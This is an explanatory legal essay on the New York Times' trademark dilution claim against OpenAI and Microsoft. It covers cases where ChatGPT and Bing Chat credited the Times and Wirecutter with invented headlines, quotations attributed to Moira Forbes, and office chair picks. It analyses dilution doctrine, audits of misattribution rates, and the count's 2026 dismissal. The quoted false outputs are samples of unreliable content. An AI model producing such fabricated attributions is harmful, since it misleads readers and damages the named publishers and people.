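# Ian Crosby and the New York Times trademark claim over content invented by ChatGPT and Bing

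## The lawsuit and the content falsely credited to the Times

*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* is a lawsuit over the use of newspaper articles to build and run artificial intelligence products. The publisher of The New York Times filed it on 27 December 2023 in the Southern District of New York, a federal trial court in Manhattan. The defendants are Microsoft and several companies belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) contained seven counts and put the damages in the billions of dollars. Five counts rest on copyright law and a sixth on New York's law of unfair competition. The seventh, trademark dilution, concerns answers in which ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat (now called Copilot) credited the Times with articles, quotations and product recommendations that it had never published.

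Trademark was an unusual ground for suing an AI company. Most disputes over generative AI had centred on copyright until then, as Lake and Park (2024) pointed out in *Hallucinations as Trademark Tarnishment* a few weeks after the filing. The Times asked to drop the dilution count in June 2026, in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), and the judge dismissed it that August. The copyright claims continue, and according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, they were awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November. The New York Times' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) marks the dilution count as voluntarily dismissed but repeats, almost word for word, the examples of invented content that had supported it.

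Ian Crosby, a partner at the law firm Susman Godfrey, is lead counsel for The New York Times. His name heads the signature block of the original complaint, though his colleague Elisha Barron signed it. Crosby signed the June 2026 motion in which the Times gave up the dilution count, and fourteen lawyers from two firms are listed there for the Times. "Crosby's argument" therefore means the argument in the pleadings filed by the team he leads. His press statements from early 2024 are about copying, so the argument about hallucination has to be taken from the pleadings.

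### What dilution means, and why a model invents a source

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that tells buyers whose goods or services they are getting. Most trademark disputes are about confusion, where a rival uses a similar name and some buyers take its product for the original. Only the owner of a famous mark can sue for dilution, which is harm to the mark's distinctiveness or reputation, and the owner can do so even if no buyer is confused. If a stranger sold badly made bicycles under a celebrated watchmaker's name, cyclists might know the watchmaker had nothing to do with them but still begin to associate the name with poor quality. Lawyers call this harm to a famous mark's reputation tarnishment, and it is the kind of dilution the Times pleaded.

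A newspaper's reputation depends largely on checking what it publishes. The New York Times says at least two editors review each piece before publication, and more review sensitive ones. An invented article carries the paper's name without having gone through any of that review.

The invented content results from how language models produce text. In its February 2024 motion to dismiss parts of the suit, OpenAI (2024) described the models as statistical engines rather than databases. Training adjusts a model's internal settings on an enormous body of text until it predicts well which words follow which. To answer a question, the model generates a likely next piece of text, then another, until the answer is complete. This basic procedure does not check whether an article exists. Newspaper headlines have a recognisable style, and Times web addresses have a regular form, with a date, a section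 name and a few words about the story. A model trained on many of these can generate a convincing headline and address for an article that was never published.

False content that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. A false attribution is a hallucination that names a real source for something the source never published. Connecting the model to a search engine helps because the model can draw on the text of real pages, but it still generates the answer piece by piece and can still produce false content. Two of the Times's examples come from Bing Chat, which used a search engine, and in one of them the user had supplied a link to the article.

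OpenAI called hallucination an ongoing problem and did not defend these errors. It said it warns users to take great care, and cited techniques that had reduced GPT-4's tendency to hallucinate by 19% to 29%. It also named more complete training data as one remedy, though in the same lawsuit the Times accuses it of infringing copyright by training on Times articles.

False attribution is nearly the opposite of regurgitation, though the two are easy to confuse. Regurgitation is model output that reproduces a training text word for word or nearly so. It tends to happen when the training data contains many copies of the same passage, and OpenAI compared it to an American who hears "I pledge allegiance" and completes the sentence by reflex. The complaint about regurgitation is that the model copied real text. A false attribution involves made-up text, so there may be no copying to complain about.

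The New York Times also objected to accurate summaries of its recommendations. It described how ChatGPT's browsing feature correctly gave all four kitchen scales recommended by Wirecutter, the paper's product-review site, and how Bing Chat correctly gave its three cordless vacuum cleaners. Wirecutter earns most of its revenue from commissions when readers buy through its links, and these answers were good enough to keep readers away. Both accurate and inaccurate answers can therefore hurt a publisher, but only inaccurate ones affect its reputation for accuracy.

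### The five examples

The complaint contains five examples of false attribution. They show that the products could produce such answers in 2023, but not how often this happened. The Times didn't state how many prompts it had tried before getting each answer, and no example involves a named reader outside the case who was misled. The examples also differ considerably in how far the user had steered the model towards the error.

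The office chair prompt hardly steered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It was a question about which office chair Wirecutter recommended as the best. GPT-4 correctly listed Wirecutter's top four picks but added the La-Z-Boy Trafford Big & Tall Executive Chair and the Fully Balans Chair. According to The New York Times, Wirecutter recommends neither. A shopper would ask this kind of question, and the four correct picks make the two false ones more believable. OpenAI replied in its motion that the answer was a short summary that urged the user to check Wirecutter's latest reviews, but that passage doesn't address the two extra chairs. A shopper who checked the reviews would have found the mistake, but many people use a chatbot to avoid reading them.

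An equally plain prompt, sent through OpenAI's API, which lets software developers prompt a model directly, asked for New York Times articles about the Covid-19 pandemic. The model returned five headlines with links, including "The U.S. Faces a Dark Winter as Covid-19 Cases Soar". The Times alleges that it never published articles under these titles and that the links lead nowhere. OpenAI agreed that the links don't work, but argued that any user would immediately recognise a hallucination because each link returns a "Page Not Found" error.

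That reply holds only for users who click the link. Even for them, a dead link is weak evidence that an article never existed, because publishers often move and delete pages. The New York Times, by contrast, alleged that people find it very hard to tell hallucinations from true output. The Times seems right judging by the headlines alone, because nothing in them shows that the articles were invented.

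In the Amazon example, the prompt asked Bing Chat for the sixth paragraph of a real article, "Inside Amazon – Wrestling Big Ideas in a Bruising Workplace". An ordinary reader would be unlikely to ask for this, and it looks like a test for copying, but the question contained nothing false and had a correct answer. Bing Chat returned a paragraph with quotations from Moira Forbes, the daughter of the publisher Steve Forbes. The New York Times says those quotations appear neither in the article nor anywhere else on the internet. It added that a faithful answer would have infringed its copyright, so the same request could wrong the paper whether the model got the paragraph right or made it up. The Times thinks users should get a link to the article instead.

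Unlike the others, this example also harms a living person. It attributes invented words to Forbes as well as to the Times, and a reader who believed them would have a false idea of what Forbes had said.

In the heart-health example, the prompt included a link to a Times article called "A Heart-Healthy Way to Eat" and asked what the paper said were "the 15 most heart-healthy foods to eat". The article contained no such list. Bing Chat supplied fifteen foods, "according to the article you provided", and The New York Times counted twelve that the article doesn't mention, including red wine in moderation. The paper had reported in April 2023 that moderate drinking has no health benefits, so the answer credited it with advice that its own reporting contradicts. The prompt contributed to the error by assuming that the list existed, but a reader who half remembers an article can easily make that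 mistake, and the linked text would have corrected it.

Of the five examples, the orange juice one least resembles normal use. The prompt asked for an essay on how the big newspapers had covered a link between orange juice and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The model cited a Times article dated 10 January 2020, "Study Finds Possible Link between Orange Juice and Non-Hodgkin's Lymphoma". The New York Times said it never published such an article. OpenAI noted that the request was made through the API Playground, a page where developers experiment with its models, and that the prompt spelled "orange" with a zero.

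The prompt's false premise mattered more than its spelling. It assumed the reporting existed and asked for an essay about it, so the model had to either contradict the user or make something up. This only partly excuses the answer, because people who have heard a health rumour are the most likely to ask about it this way, and an invented headline from a trusted newspaper is about the worst answer they could get.

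Of the five prompts, the three about the chairs, the Covid-19 headlines and the Forbes quotations contain no false assumption. A sceptic can fairly set aside the orange juice essay and discount the list of foods somewhat.

### The "hacking" charge

OpenAI's first public response to the suit, in January 2024, was about copying. The company called regurgitation a "rare bug" and suggested that the Times had manipulated its prompts and picked its examples from many attempts (Fortune, 2024). Crosby replied that OpenAI had conceded using the newspaper's work to build ChatGPT.

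OpenAI used stronger language in its February motion, writing that "the Times paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It gave details about Exhibit J, an attachment to the complaint with 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing text from Times articles. OpenAI said that getting those results took tens of thousands of attempts, exploiting a bug, and using prompts that contained portions of the articles the Times wanted the model to reproduce. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not name the "hired gun" or accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law.

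Ten pages into the motion, however, OpenAI extended the accusation to the invented content, writing that the complaint's examples of both regurgitation and hallucination came after "what appears to have been prolonged and extensive efforts to hack" its models. This broader accusation is hedged and lacks the details that support it for Exhibit J. It also fits the hallucination examples badly. The whole Covid-19 prompt is a single polite sentence, and any shopper might type the chair question. OpenAI could fairly say that the Times may have discarded many correct answers before it got these. OpenAI also complained that the Times had refused a request to share its results, which, if true, denied OpenAI an early chance to fix the errors.

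Crosby's answer dealt only with copying. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal, he said that what OpenAI called hacking was "simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence" that the company had stolen and reproduced the paper's work. He also stressed that OpenAI did not dispute having copied that work without permission, according to PYMNTS's *New York Times Says OpenAI ‘Hacking’ Claim is ‘Bizarre’*. Two weeks later, The New York Times' *Plaintiff’s Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants’ Partial Motion* (2024) made the same argument in court. It called the charge "as irrelevant as it is false" and explained that the Times had prompted GPT-4 with the opening words or sentences of its own articles. This accounts for Exhibit J, but not for how the Times obtained the outputs about the chairs or the red wine.

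OpenAI has since narrowed the accusation again. In its running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which it has updated into autumn 2026, OpenAI still accuses the Times of manipulating prompts, but only to force regurgitation.

### How often assistants misattribute news

All five examples date from 2023 and came from products that are long obsolete. Later audits give a better idea of how common the problem is, though each measures something slightly different.

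Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025). They took ten articles from each of twenty publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages, much like the Covid-19 links. Because the excerpts were genuine, the test shows how often the tools credited real text to the wrong source, not how often they made up text and credited it to a newspaper.

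A BBC study from February 2025, *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants*, is closer to the Forbes quotations. BBC journalists asked four assistants 100 questions about the news and checked the answers against BBC reporting. They found that 13% of the quotations the assistants credited to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article cited.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC then ran a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers. About 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details.

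AI companies have replaced the models in all three studies, so none of these percentages should be read as the rate for late 2026. The true rate of false attribution in the strict sense is probably well below 31%, because that category also covers much else. But OpenAI says over a billion people use its models each week, so even a rare error would put a newspaper's name on many things it never published.

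## The dilution argument, premise by premise

The dilution claim, Count VII, takes up little more than a page of the 69-page complaint. In seven numbered paragraphs, The New York Times argued that it owns famous trademarks and that the defendants use them for profit in the answers their products generate. It said the defendants damage its "reputation for accuracy, originality, and quality" by attaching the marks to "lower quality and inaccurate writing", and that they carry on despite knowing about the errors.

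The claim rests on section 43(c) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute (15 U.S.C. § 1125(c)).

| What the Times alleged in Count VII | What section 43(c) requires |
|---|---|
| "The New York Times", "nytimes" and "nytimes.com" are distinctive and famous (paragraphs 199 and 200) | The plaintiff owns a distinctive mark that the general consuming public of the United States widely recognises |
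| The defendants use the marks in outputs, for profit and without permission (201) | The defendant began using a mark or trade name in commerce after the plaintiff's mark became famous, and no exclusion applies |
| They put the marks on inaccurate writing, which is tarnishment (202) | The use is likely to create an association that harms the famous mark's reputation |
| They know about the false attributions and continue to profit (203) | Nothing for an injunction; for money, wilful intent to harm the mark's reputation |
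| The Times has suffered reputational harm and will lose money (204) | Likely harm to reputation is enough, without proof of confusion or financial loss |

### Fame and the missing Wirecutter mark

Fame is the easiest premise to establish for the newspaper's own name. Courts can consider how widely the owner has publicised the mark, how much is sold under it, whether it is registered and how many people recognise it. The Times has published since 1851 and had about ten million subscribers when it sued. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) ruled that even regional newspapers had adequately pleaded fame.

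The office chair answer is harder to fit into the dilution argument. GPT-4 credited the two extra chairs to Wirecutter, and the complaint describes the harm as damage to Wirecutter's brand, but Wirecutter is not among the three marks listed in Count VII. The Times wrote that it owned several marks "including" those three, which left a little room to argue that the list was incomplete, but it never added Wirecutter. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), which shows the abandoned count as deleted text, still lists the same three marks.

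A later lawsuit, which the Times brought against the AI search company Perplexity partly over hallucinations, suggests why. In its motion to dismiss, Perplexity (2026) said it had earlier objected that The New York Times Company did not own the Wirecutter mark and so could not sue over it. The Times had responded by adding Wirecutter, Inc. as a plaintiff. The New York Times Company is the only plaintiff in the OpenAI case, so if Perplexity was right about ownership, adding the mark to Count VII would have meant adding another plaintiff.

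Wirecutter would then have had to prove its own fame, and Perplexity argued that Wirecutter isn't famous enough. A ruling in the publisher Ziff Davis's separate suit against OpenAI suggests this objection is serious. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, the judge found that Ziff Davis had adequately alleged fame for the news site Mashable, but not for CNET, PCMag or the games site IGN. Like Wirecutter, CNET and PCMag are well known for product reviews. The judge assessed what Ziff Davis had alleged about each site, so a fuller complaint might do better. But a large readership among shoppers doesn't guarantee recognition by the general public.

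The Times could have argued that shoppers know it owns Wirecutter and would think less of the newspaper too. Some surely would, but that would harm the mark "The New York Times" only indirectly, and given the marks the Times pleaded, the chair example probably fails at this first step. The other steps still matter because a publisher that owned a famous review brand could bring the same claim.

### A false label or a false report

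Congress defined tarnishment as an "association arising from the similarity" between a brand name and a famous one, when that association harms the famous brand's reputation. This wording suits a dispute between two brands, such as *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue* (2003), in which the owner of Victoria's Secret sued a small shop called Victor's Little Secret. *Tarnishment and the FTDA* (2004) recounts that the Supreme Court doubted in that case whether the 1995 dilution statute covered tarnishment at all. Congress has since added tarnishment to the statute, but the definition seems to assume two marks, and ChatGPT uses only the Times's own mark when it names the newspaper.

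*Tiffany v. eBay* (2010) strengthens this objection. Tiffany, the jeweller, sued eBay because sellers on the site were offering counterfeit Tiffany goods. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the trial court in Manhattan, rejected the dilution claim because there was "no second mark or product" to tarnish the name. eBay had used "Tiffany" to tell shoppers that genuine Tiffany jewellery was for sale on its site, and never to name something of its own. OpenAI could similarly argue that its product is called ChatGPT and that the Times's name appears in answers only as a reference to the Times.

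But the judges wrote "mark or product", so a second product may be enough. They also accepted that counterfeiting might dilute a brand, and cleared eBay because it "did not itself sell the goods", which other people had made and listed. If an invented Times article is a kind of counterfeit, the company whose model generated it is in a worse position than eBay was, because nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft supplies the text of their products' answers.

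Whether invented content is a counterfeit depends on how the name is used. Bing Chat presented the invented Forbes quotations as the sixth paragraph of a Times article. This is very close to a false label, because the user asked for part of the newspaper and got an imitation. In the office chair answer, ChatGPT misreported Wirecutter's opinion. The user could see that the summary came from ChatGPT, and most people would call the mistake a false report about Wirecutter, not a product sold under Wirecutter's name. The invented Covid-19 headlines fall somewhere between these cases, since they were presented as the titles of Times articles but came with no article text.

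It may also matter whether the user or the model brought up the name. Perplexity argued that citing a source is especially innocent when the user's own prompt mentions the trademark. In four of the Times's five examples, the user had asked about the Times or Wirecutter. In the fifth, the orange juice essay, the prompt as the complaint describes it mentioned only major newspapers, and the model named the Times. That essay is otherwise the weakest of the five examples, but it is one of the better ones for the Times on this point.

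Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the Times's case, has allowed a similar theory to survive a motion to dismiss. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, read the decision as accepting that a publisher can sue for dilution when a famous mark appears on AI output that does not contain the publisher's content. But OpenAI's objection, as Loeb & Loeb describes it, was about fame, so the ruling may be of little help in deciding whether tarnishment needs a second mark. The text of the definition favours the defendants. The counterfeit comparison is still arguable, but it is much stronger for the Forbes quotations than for the chairs.

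### The exclusions

Congress also excluded some uses of a famous mark from the dilution law. The most obvious one here is nominative use, which means using a mark to refer to its owner, as in "the Times reported". Perplexity set out the usual test: the defendant needs the name to identify the owner's product, uses no more of it than necessary, and doesn't suggest that the owner sponsors or endorses the defendant. An accurate citation easily passes this test, as does attributing to Wirecutter the four chairs it had actually recommended.

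For the two extra chairs, there was no recommendation for the name to identify. FindLaw's *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc* (2010) summarises the nominative use defence as covering a use that is necessary to describe the plaintiff's product, and it is hard to see how a company can need a name to describe a product that doesn't exist. Judge Colleen McMahon took this view in a suit by a group of publishers against the AI company Cohere, when she refused to dismiss the trademark claims in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (McMahon, 2025). Mondaq's *Cited and Indicted* quotes her as holding that nominative use doesn't let a defendant falsely "attribute its own goods to the plaintiff".

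That is the Times's best answer, but it is incomplete. McMahon was addressing an allegation of false affiliation, and whether the text was Cohere's "own goods" is the same question that separates the Forbes quotations from the chairs. The Second Circuit also gave an example in *Tiffany* that helps OpenAI. Suppose Brand X Coffee advertises that nine out of ten New Yorkers preferred it to Brand Y in a taste test. The court thought that naming Brand Y might be fair use even if the result was made up, though Brand Y could then sue for false advertising. By that reasoning, a false statement about Wirecutter can be a nominative use of its name, and other areas of law deal with the falsehood.

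Dilution law also excludes "all forms of news reporting and news commentary". The wording doesn't limit the exclusion to accurate reporting, so it would presumably protect a newspaper that misquoted the Times by mistake. OpenAI might invoke it for an essay about press coverage of a health scare. But it would then have to present its model's output as journalism, which is hard to reconcile with its advice that users should check the output. It would be even harder for OpenAI to describe a list of office chairs as news.

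The exclusion for noncommercial use is probably the bigger problem for the Times. In Count VII, it relied on the defendants producing generative AI "for profit". But publishers sell novels and newspapers for profit, and courts don't treat every sentence in them as commercial speech, which at its core is speech that proposes a transaction. Perplexity raised this point when it objected that the Times's later complaint called the use of its marks beside hallucinations a "commercial transaction" without explaining how an inaccurate answer could be one. The chair answer is closer to commerce than the orange juice essay because it helps someone decide what to buy, but the Times didn't suggest in its complaint against OpenAI that the company earned anything if the user bought a La-Z-Boy. The Times would have to persuade a court that the answer itself is the merchandise, since ChatGPT subscribers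 pay for answers.

### Whether readers blame the newspaper

Even if no exclusion applies, the use must be likely to harm the mark's reputation. ILN IP Insider's *The Theory of Dilution Crosses the Pond* (2026) criticises American courts that find dilution merely because people associate one mark with another, and argues that the statute also requires harm. So the appearance of the Times's name next to bad text must also be likely to make people think less of the newspaper.

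Inaccuracy can do this kind of harm. In *Tiffany*, the Second Circuit repeated an older description of tarnishment as usually happening when someone links a trademark to "products of shoddy quality" or shows it in an "unwholesome or unsavory context". An invented office chair recommendation fits the first part of that description, though not the second, because it is shoddy work by the standards of a site that promotes itself on its testing. A newspaper has an even stronger argument because its reputation rests on accuracy.

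It is less clear that readers would hold the error against the publisher. A shopper might buy the La-Z-Boy because ChatGPT listed it among Wirecutter's picks. If the chair is comfortable, Wirecutter's reputation doesn't suffer and may improve. If the chair is terrible and the shopper looks up the review, they will find that Wirecutter never recommended it and will probably blame ChatGPT. Wirecutter's reputation is harmed when a disappointed shopper never checks. There may be many such shoppers, but it would take evidence to show how many. With news, the mistake may take longer to come out. Someone who believes that the Times recommended red wine for the heart might learn years later that the advice was bad, without ever learning that the Times didn't give it.

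The Times cited no survey of readers in Count VII. It didn't need one to file a complaint, but it would have wanted one at trial. A simple experiment would be to show some people the actual chair answer and others a version without the two invented picks, tell both groups how the chairs performed, and ask how much they trusted Wirecutter. Lawyers have mostly relied on intuition instead. Kramarsky, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*, thought that attaching false facts to the Times's name hurt its reputation and made for "a pretty good claim". That intuition is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how often readers blame the paper.

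This account of the harm also creates a tension in the Times's case. A dilution claim has the advantage that the owner needn't prove confusion, but a false attribution mainly hurts the Times if readers believe it. The Times said in its complaint that hallucinations lead users to "incorrectly believe" that it had vetted and published the information. That is confusion about the information's source, and in the Perplexity suit the Times added a claim for false designation of origin, which addresses confusion directly. False attributions could also do harm without being believed, because people who see many fake Times citations might start to distrust real ones, but the Times didn't develop this argument in Count VII.

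If the harm depends on belief, warnings matter more than they usually would in a dilution case. In discussing false advertising in *Tiffany*, the Second Circuit said that "a disclaimer might suffice" to keep eBay's advertisements from misleading people. OpenAI's general warning about mistakes does little for someone looking at six chairs, who still can't tell which two are invented. A note beside each chair showing whether the chatbot had found it on Wirecutter's page would help far more.

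### What the Times could have won

The normal remedy for dilution is an injunction, which a court can grant whatever the defendant intended. Money is much harder to get, because § 1125(c)(5) lets a court award it for tarnishment only if the defendant "willfully intended to harm the reputation of the famous mark". The Times alleged that the defendants "are aware" of the false attributions, continue to profit, and have therefore "intentionally violated" the statute. But knowing that a product makes mistakes about a newspaper is different from wanting to damage it. OpenAI loses users when its answers are wrong, and its motion against the regional newspapers (OpenAI, 2024) listed hallucination as one of "Two Fringe Behaviors", as a company would describe a defect. On the facts in Count VII, the Times had little chance of damages for dilution.

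The allegation about profit would have better suited a claim of blurring, the other form of dilution. Blurring weakens a famous mark's distinctiveness, and a plaintiff can recover money for it if the defendant wilfully intended to "trade on the recognition" of the mark. The Times pleaded only tarnishment. Blurring would have been difficult to prove anyway, because an answer that names the Times makes people think of the Times and not of some other business.

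An injunction could have been valuable, but a judge would have had trouble writing one. A ban on mentioning the Times would prevent accurate citations, which the law protects. An order never to attribute to the paper anything it hadn't published would be fairer, but no developer could promise perfect compliance, because the model generates likely text. A more practical order might require the product to find a real page before naming a Times article, and to link to it, as the Times wanted. This would probably have stopped the Covid-19 headlines and the orange juice article. It would not have stopped the heart-health answer, because Bing Chat had the link to that article and still listed foods that weren't in it. The two extra chairs could have appeared in the same way.

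The most drastic demand in the complaint is the destruction of every GPT model and training set that incorporates the Times's work. The Times based this demand on section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, not on Count VII, the dilution count. The June 2026 version of the complaint still includes the demand but no longer includes that count.

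## What the court decided and what it left undecided

No judge ruled on whether the Times's dilution argument works. On 4 April 2025, Judge Stein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York let several trademark dilution claims go ahead in an opinion with the Times's name at the top. The *Opinion* covered three lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, brought by the Times, the Center for Investigative Reporting (a nonprofit newsroom), and the New York Daily News with seven other regional newspapers. All the dilution claims Stein ruled on were in the third lawsuit, which he called the Daily News action. Near the start of the *Opinion*, he listed every claim the defendants wanted him to dismiss. Count VII of the Times's complaint, its dilution claim, isn't on that list and stayed in the case because nobody had challenged it.

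Short summaries tend to omit this distinction. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) introduces the plaintiffs together and reports that the court allowed dilution claims "to proceed", so a reader would naturally assume the Times's claim was one of them. The background section of the opinion can also mislead, because Stein quoted the Times's complaint there in describing some hallucinations as "demonstrably (but not recognizably) false". This was not a finding about ChatGPT, since a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the alleged facts are true.

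The defendants probably didn't challenge Count VII because their best early argument, which OpenAI made against the regional papers, was that the papers' names weren't famous enough. OpenAI could hardly have said that about The New York Times.

### The regional newspapers' claims

Four of the eight newspapers claimed dilution: the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, The Mercury News of San Jose and The Denver Post. They complained of tarnishment in nearly the same words as the Times, so a ruling on tarnishment would have applied almost directly to the Times's Count VII. But OpenAI disputed only whether the four names were famous, and that was the only part of the federal claim Stein decided.

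Stein found that the papers had alleged enough about the fame of their marks. Each had been publishing for more than a century, and they had readers in all 50 states. National broadcasters such as CNN and Fox News had featured their stories. Together they had won 30 Pulitzer Prizes, ranging from two for The Mercury News to eleven for the Daily News. He contrasted these details with earlier cases in which a company had only declared its mark famous or said it spent a lot on advertising.

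Stein decided only that the papers' allegations, if true, made a plausible case for fame. At trial, they would have had to show that the general public across the United States recognises their names, and some of the facts he listed are weak evidence of that. Pulitzer Prizes show that journalists admire a newspaper, and the papers' 40,000 copyright registrations show that they have published a great deal, but neither shows that a shopper in Florida has heard of The Mercury News. A survey would be much better evidence.

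The same four papers also sued under section 360-l of New York's General Business Law, a state dilution statute that the Times hadn't used. The statute lets a court order a defendant to stop diluting a mark or injuring its owner's business reputation. Microsoft argued that the claim violated the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule courts derived from Congress's constitutional power over interstate trade. The rule stops a state from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate trade too heavily. Microsoft said the newspapers were in effect asking New York to regulate commerce in other states.

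Stein disagreed. The statute covers marks on goods sold or transported in New York, so it doesn't directly regulate sales anywhere else. He also relied on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a state law isn't invalid merely because it affects how companies behave elsewhere. Libel and securities laws do that too. Microsoft needed to show that New York was favouring its own businesses, but it named no out-of-state competitor that the statute put at a disadvantage. It could also have argued that the burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed the local benefits, but it didn't.

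The ruling removed one objection to using state dilution law against chatbot companies. In their motions, Microsoft and OpenAI did not question whether an invented article harms the newspaper it names.

### When naming Wirecutter helped the defendants

Stein did rule on the Times's own unfair competition claim, which accused the defendants of misappropriating Wirecutter's recommendations. ChatGPT and Bing Chat had given users the recommendations without the links that earn Wirecutter its commissions, but they had named their source, which hurt the Times's claim.

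This was a state-law claim, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state claims that protect essentially the same rights as copyright. "Hot news" claims are a narrow exception that goes back to a 1918 Supreme Court case between two news agencies. The plaintiff must show that its information is valuable because it is timely, that the defendant is free-riding on the work of gathering it, and that this free-riding threatens the existence of the plaintiff's product.

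Stein found that the Wirecutter claim failed on timeliness and on free-riding. The Times's lawyers argued at the hearing that reviews published for Black Friday or Christmas are time-sensitive, but the complaint described a catalogue built through long testing and a loss of commissions that could happen at any time of year. Free-riding in this context means selling news as if the defendant had gathered it, and the chatbots had credited Wirecutter by name. Stein added that the recommendations would have had little value to users without that credit, since the prompts had asked specifically for Wirecutter's picks. He dismissed the claim with prejudice, so the Times can't bring it again.

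The dilution claim depends on the same practice of crediting Wirecutter, but only where the credit is false. In the office chair answer, the credit was accurate for the four chairs Wirecutter had recommended, and it would have helped to defeat a misappropriation claim. The answer also credited Wirecutter with recommending two extra chairs, and that false credit was the wrong the Times complained about. The Times could therefore lose on misappropriation and still argue dilution without contradicting itself.

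Both sides in a dilution case could use Stein's remark about value. A publisher could cite it to argue that the name makes the answer valuable, so an AI company benefits from the mark even when the recommendation is wrong. OpenAI could cite the second half, that the user had asked for Wirecutter by name, and argue that its model was only answering the question.

Stein accepted that the defendants might well be misappropriating Wirecutter's work and harming the Times, but he said this was a matter for copyright law. In the same opinion, he held that mostly bulleted chatbot summaries of the Center for Investigative Reporting's articles were too different from the originals to infringe copyright. If other judges agree, a publisher may have no remedy when a chatbot correctly lists its recommendations in new words, but may have a better chance of one when the chatbot gets them wrong.

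### The Ziff Davis ruling

Stein considered dilution again on 15 December 2025, in the Ziff Davis suit. Ziff Davis had sued over seven marks, and Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed the federal dilution claim for six of them but allowed it for Mashable. OpenAI's public account of the litigation counts the trademark claims among those he dismissed, which is only partly true.

Dilution law protects marks, and Stein found that for six of the sites, Ziff Davis had described well-known publications without alleging that they operated under well-known marks. The complaint did say that Mashable did its business "under the MASHABLE Mark". Audience size doesn't explain the result, since Mashable averaged 12.9 million visitors a month and the six losing sites ranged from 3.2 million to 23.9 million. Stein also noted that Ziff Davis hadn't said how much it advertised any of the six marks,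 and had given revenue only for whole groups of sites. A website called CNET obviously operates under the name CNET, so Ziff Davis could probably have fixed much of the problem by redrafting.

The ruling is therefore weaker evidence against Wirecutter's fame than the list of losing marks suggests. OpenAI had argued that Ziff Davis's sites were known only within their niches, but Stein didn't hold that a review site is too specialised to be famous. A publisher suing over invented product recommendations would need to plead facts about the mark itself, including how widely the publisher advertises it and how much revenue the publisher earns under it.

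As in the Daily News action, OpenAI disputed only fame, so Stein didn't decide whether an invented attribution can dilute a mark.

### How Count VII ended

The Times kept Count VII through two amended versions of its complaint. A change in copyright law, unrelated to trademarks, led to a third. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which made it harder to hold a company liable for its users' copyright infringement, because the company must now have intended people to use its service for infringement. OpenAI asked Stein to throw out the claims that depended on the old rule.

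In its response of 25 June, The New York Times agreed to drop one of its contributory infringement claims and asked to rewrite another, which was against Microsoft. It said it would also drop its trademark dilution claim "in the interest of judicial economy", meaning to save the court's time, and gave no other reason. OpenAI's motion hadn't challenged the dilution claim, so the Times wasn't dropping it to avoid an imminent ruling.

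Cost is a likely explanation. The Times would have had to prove harm to its reputation, probably with a survey, for a claim unlikely to win damages. It also had to prepare copyright claims worth far more. The Times doesn't seem to have given up on trademark claims in general. About six weeks earlier, it had urged another judge not to pare down its copyright and trademark suit against Perplexity, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

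The regional newspapers filed an almost identical request to drop their dilution claims. Daily News (2026) disclosed in a footnote that OpenAI had consented only on condition that the dismissal was with prejudice, which means the newspapers cannot bring the claims again.

The proposed third amended complaint that The New York Times attached to its request has four live counts, all under copyright law. Three are for infringement, and in the fourth The Times accuses OpenAI of removing copyright notices and similar information from articles. In the introduction, The Times still alleges that the defendants' tools "wrongly attribute false information to The Times", but none of the four counts depends on that allegation.

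On 6 August 2026, Stein refused to let the newspapers add a new contributory infringement theory against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause for it "at this late stage" (quoted in MLex, *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft*, 2026). He gave them fifteen days to file complaints that matched his order. In the same order, he dismissed the dilution claims of the Times and the Daily News papers with prejudice (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

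Count VII is no longer part of the case, and the Times can't bring it against OpenAI or Microsoft again. Ziff Davis had also asked to drop its dilution claims, including the Mashable claim it had won the right to pursue, but got slightly better terms. Stein had earlier paused the parts of its suit about newer models such as GPT-5, and he dismissed the dilution claims over those models without prejudice, so Ziff Davis could still sue over them.

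OpenAI presents the August orders as a sign that the publishers' claims don't "hold up under scrutiny". That is misleading for the dilution claims, because the publishers withdrew them and Stein never examined the argument behind them. His order binds the parties, but it contains no reasoning about tarnishment that another judge could follow or reject.

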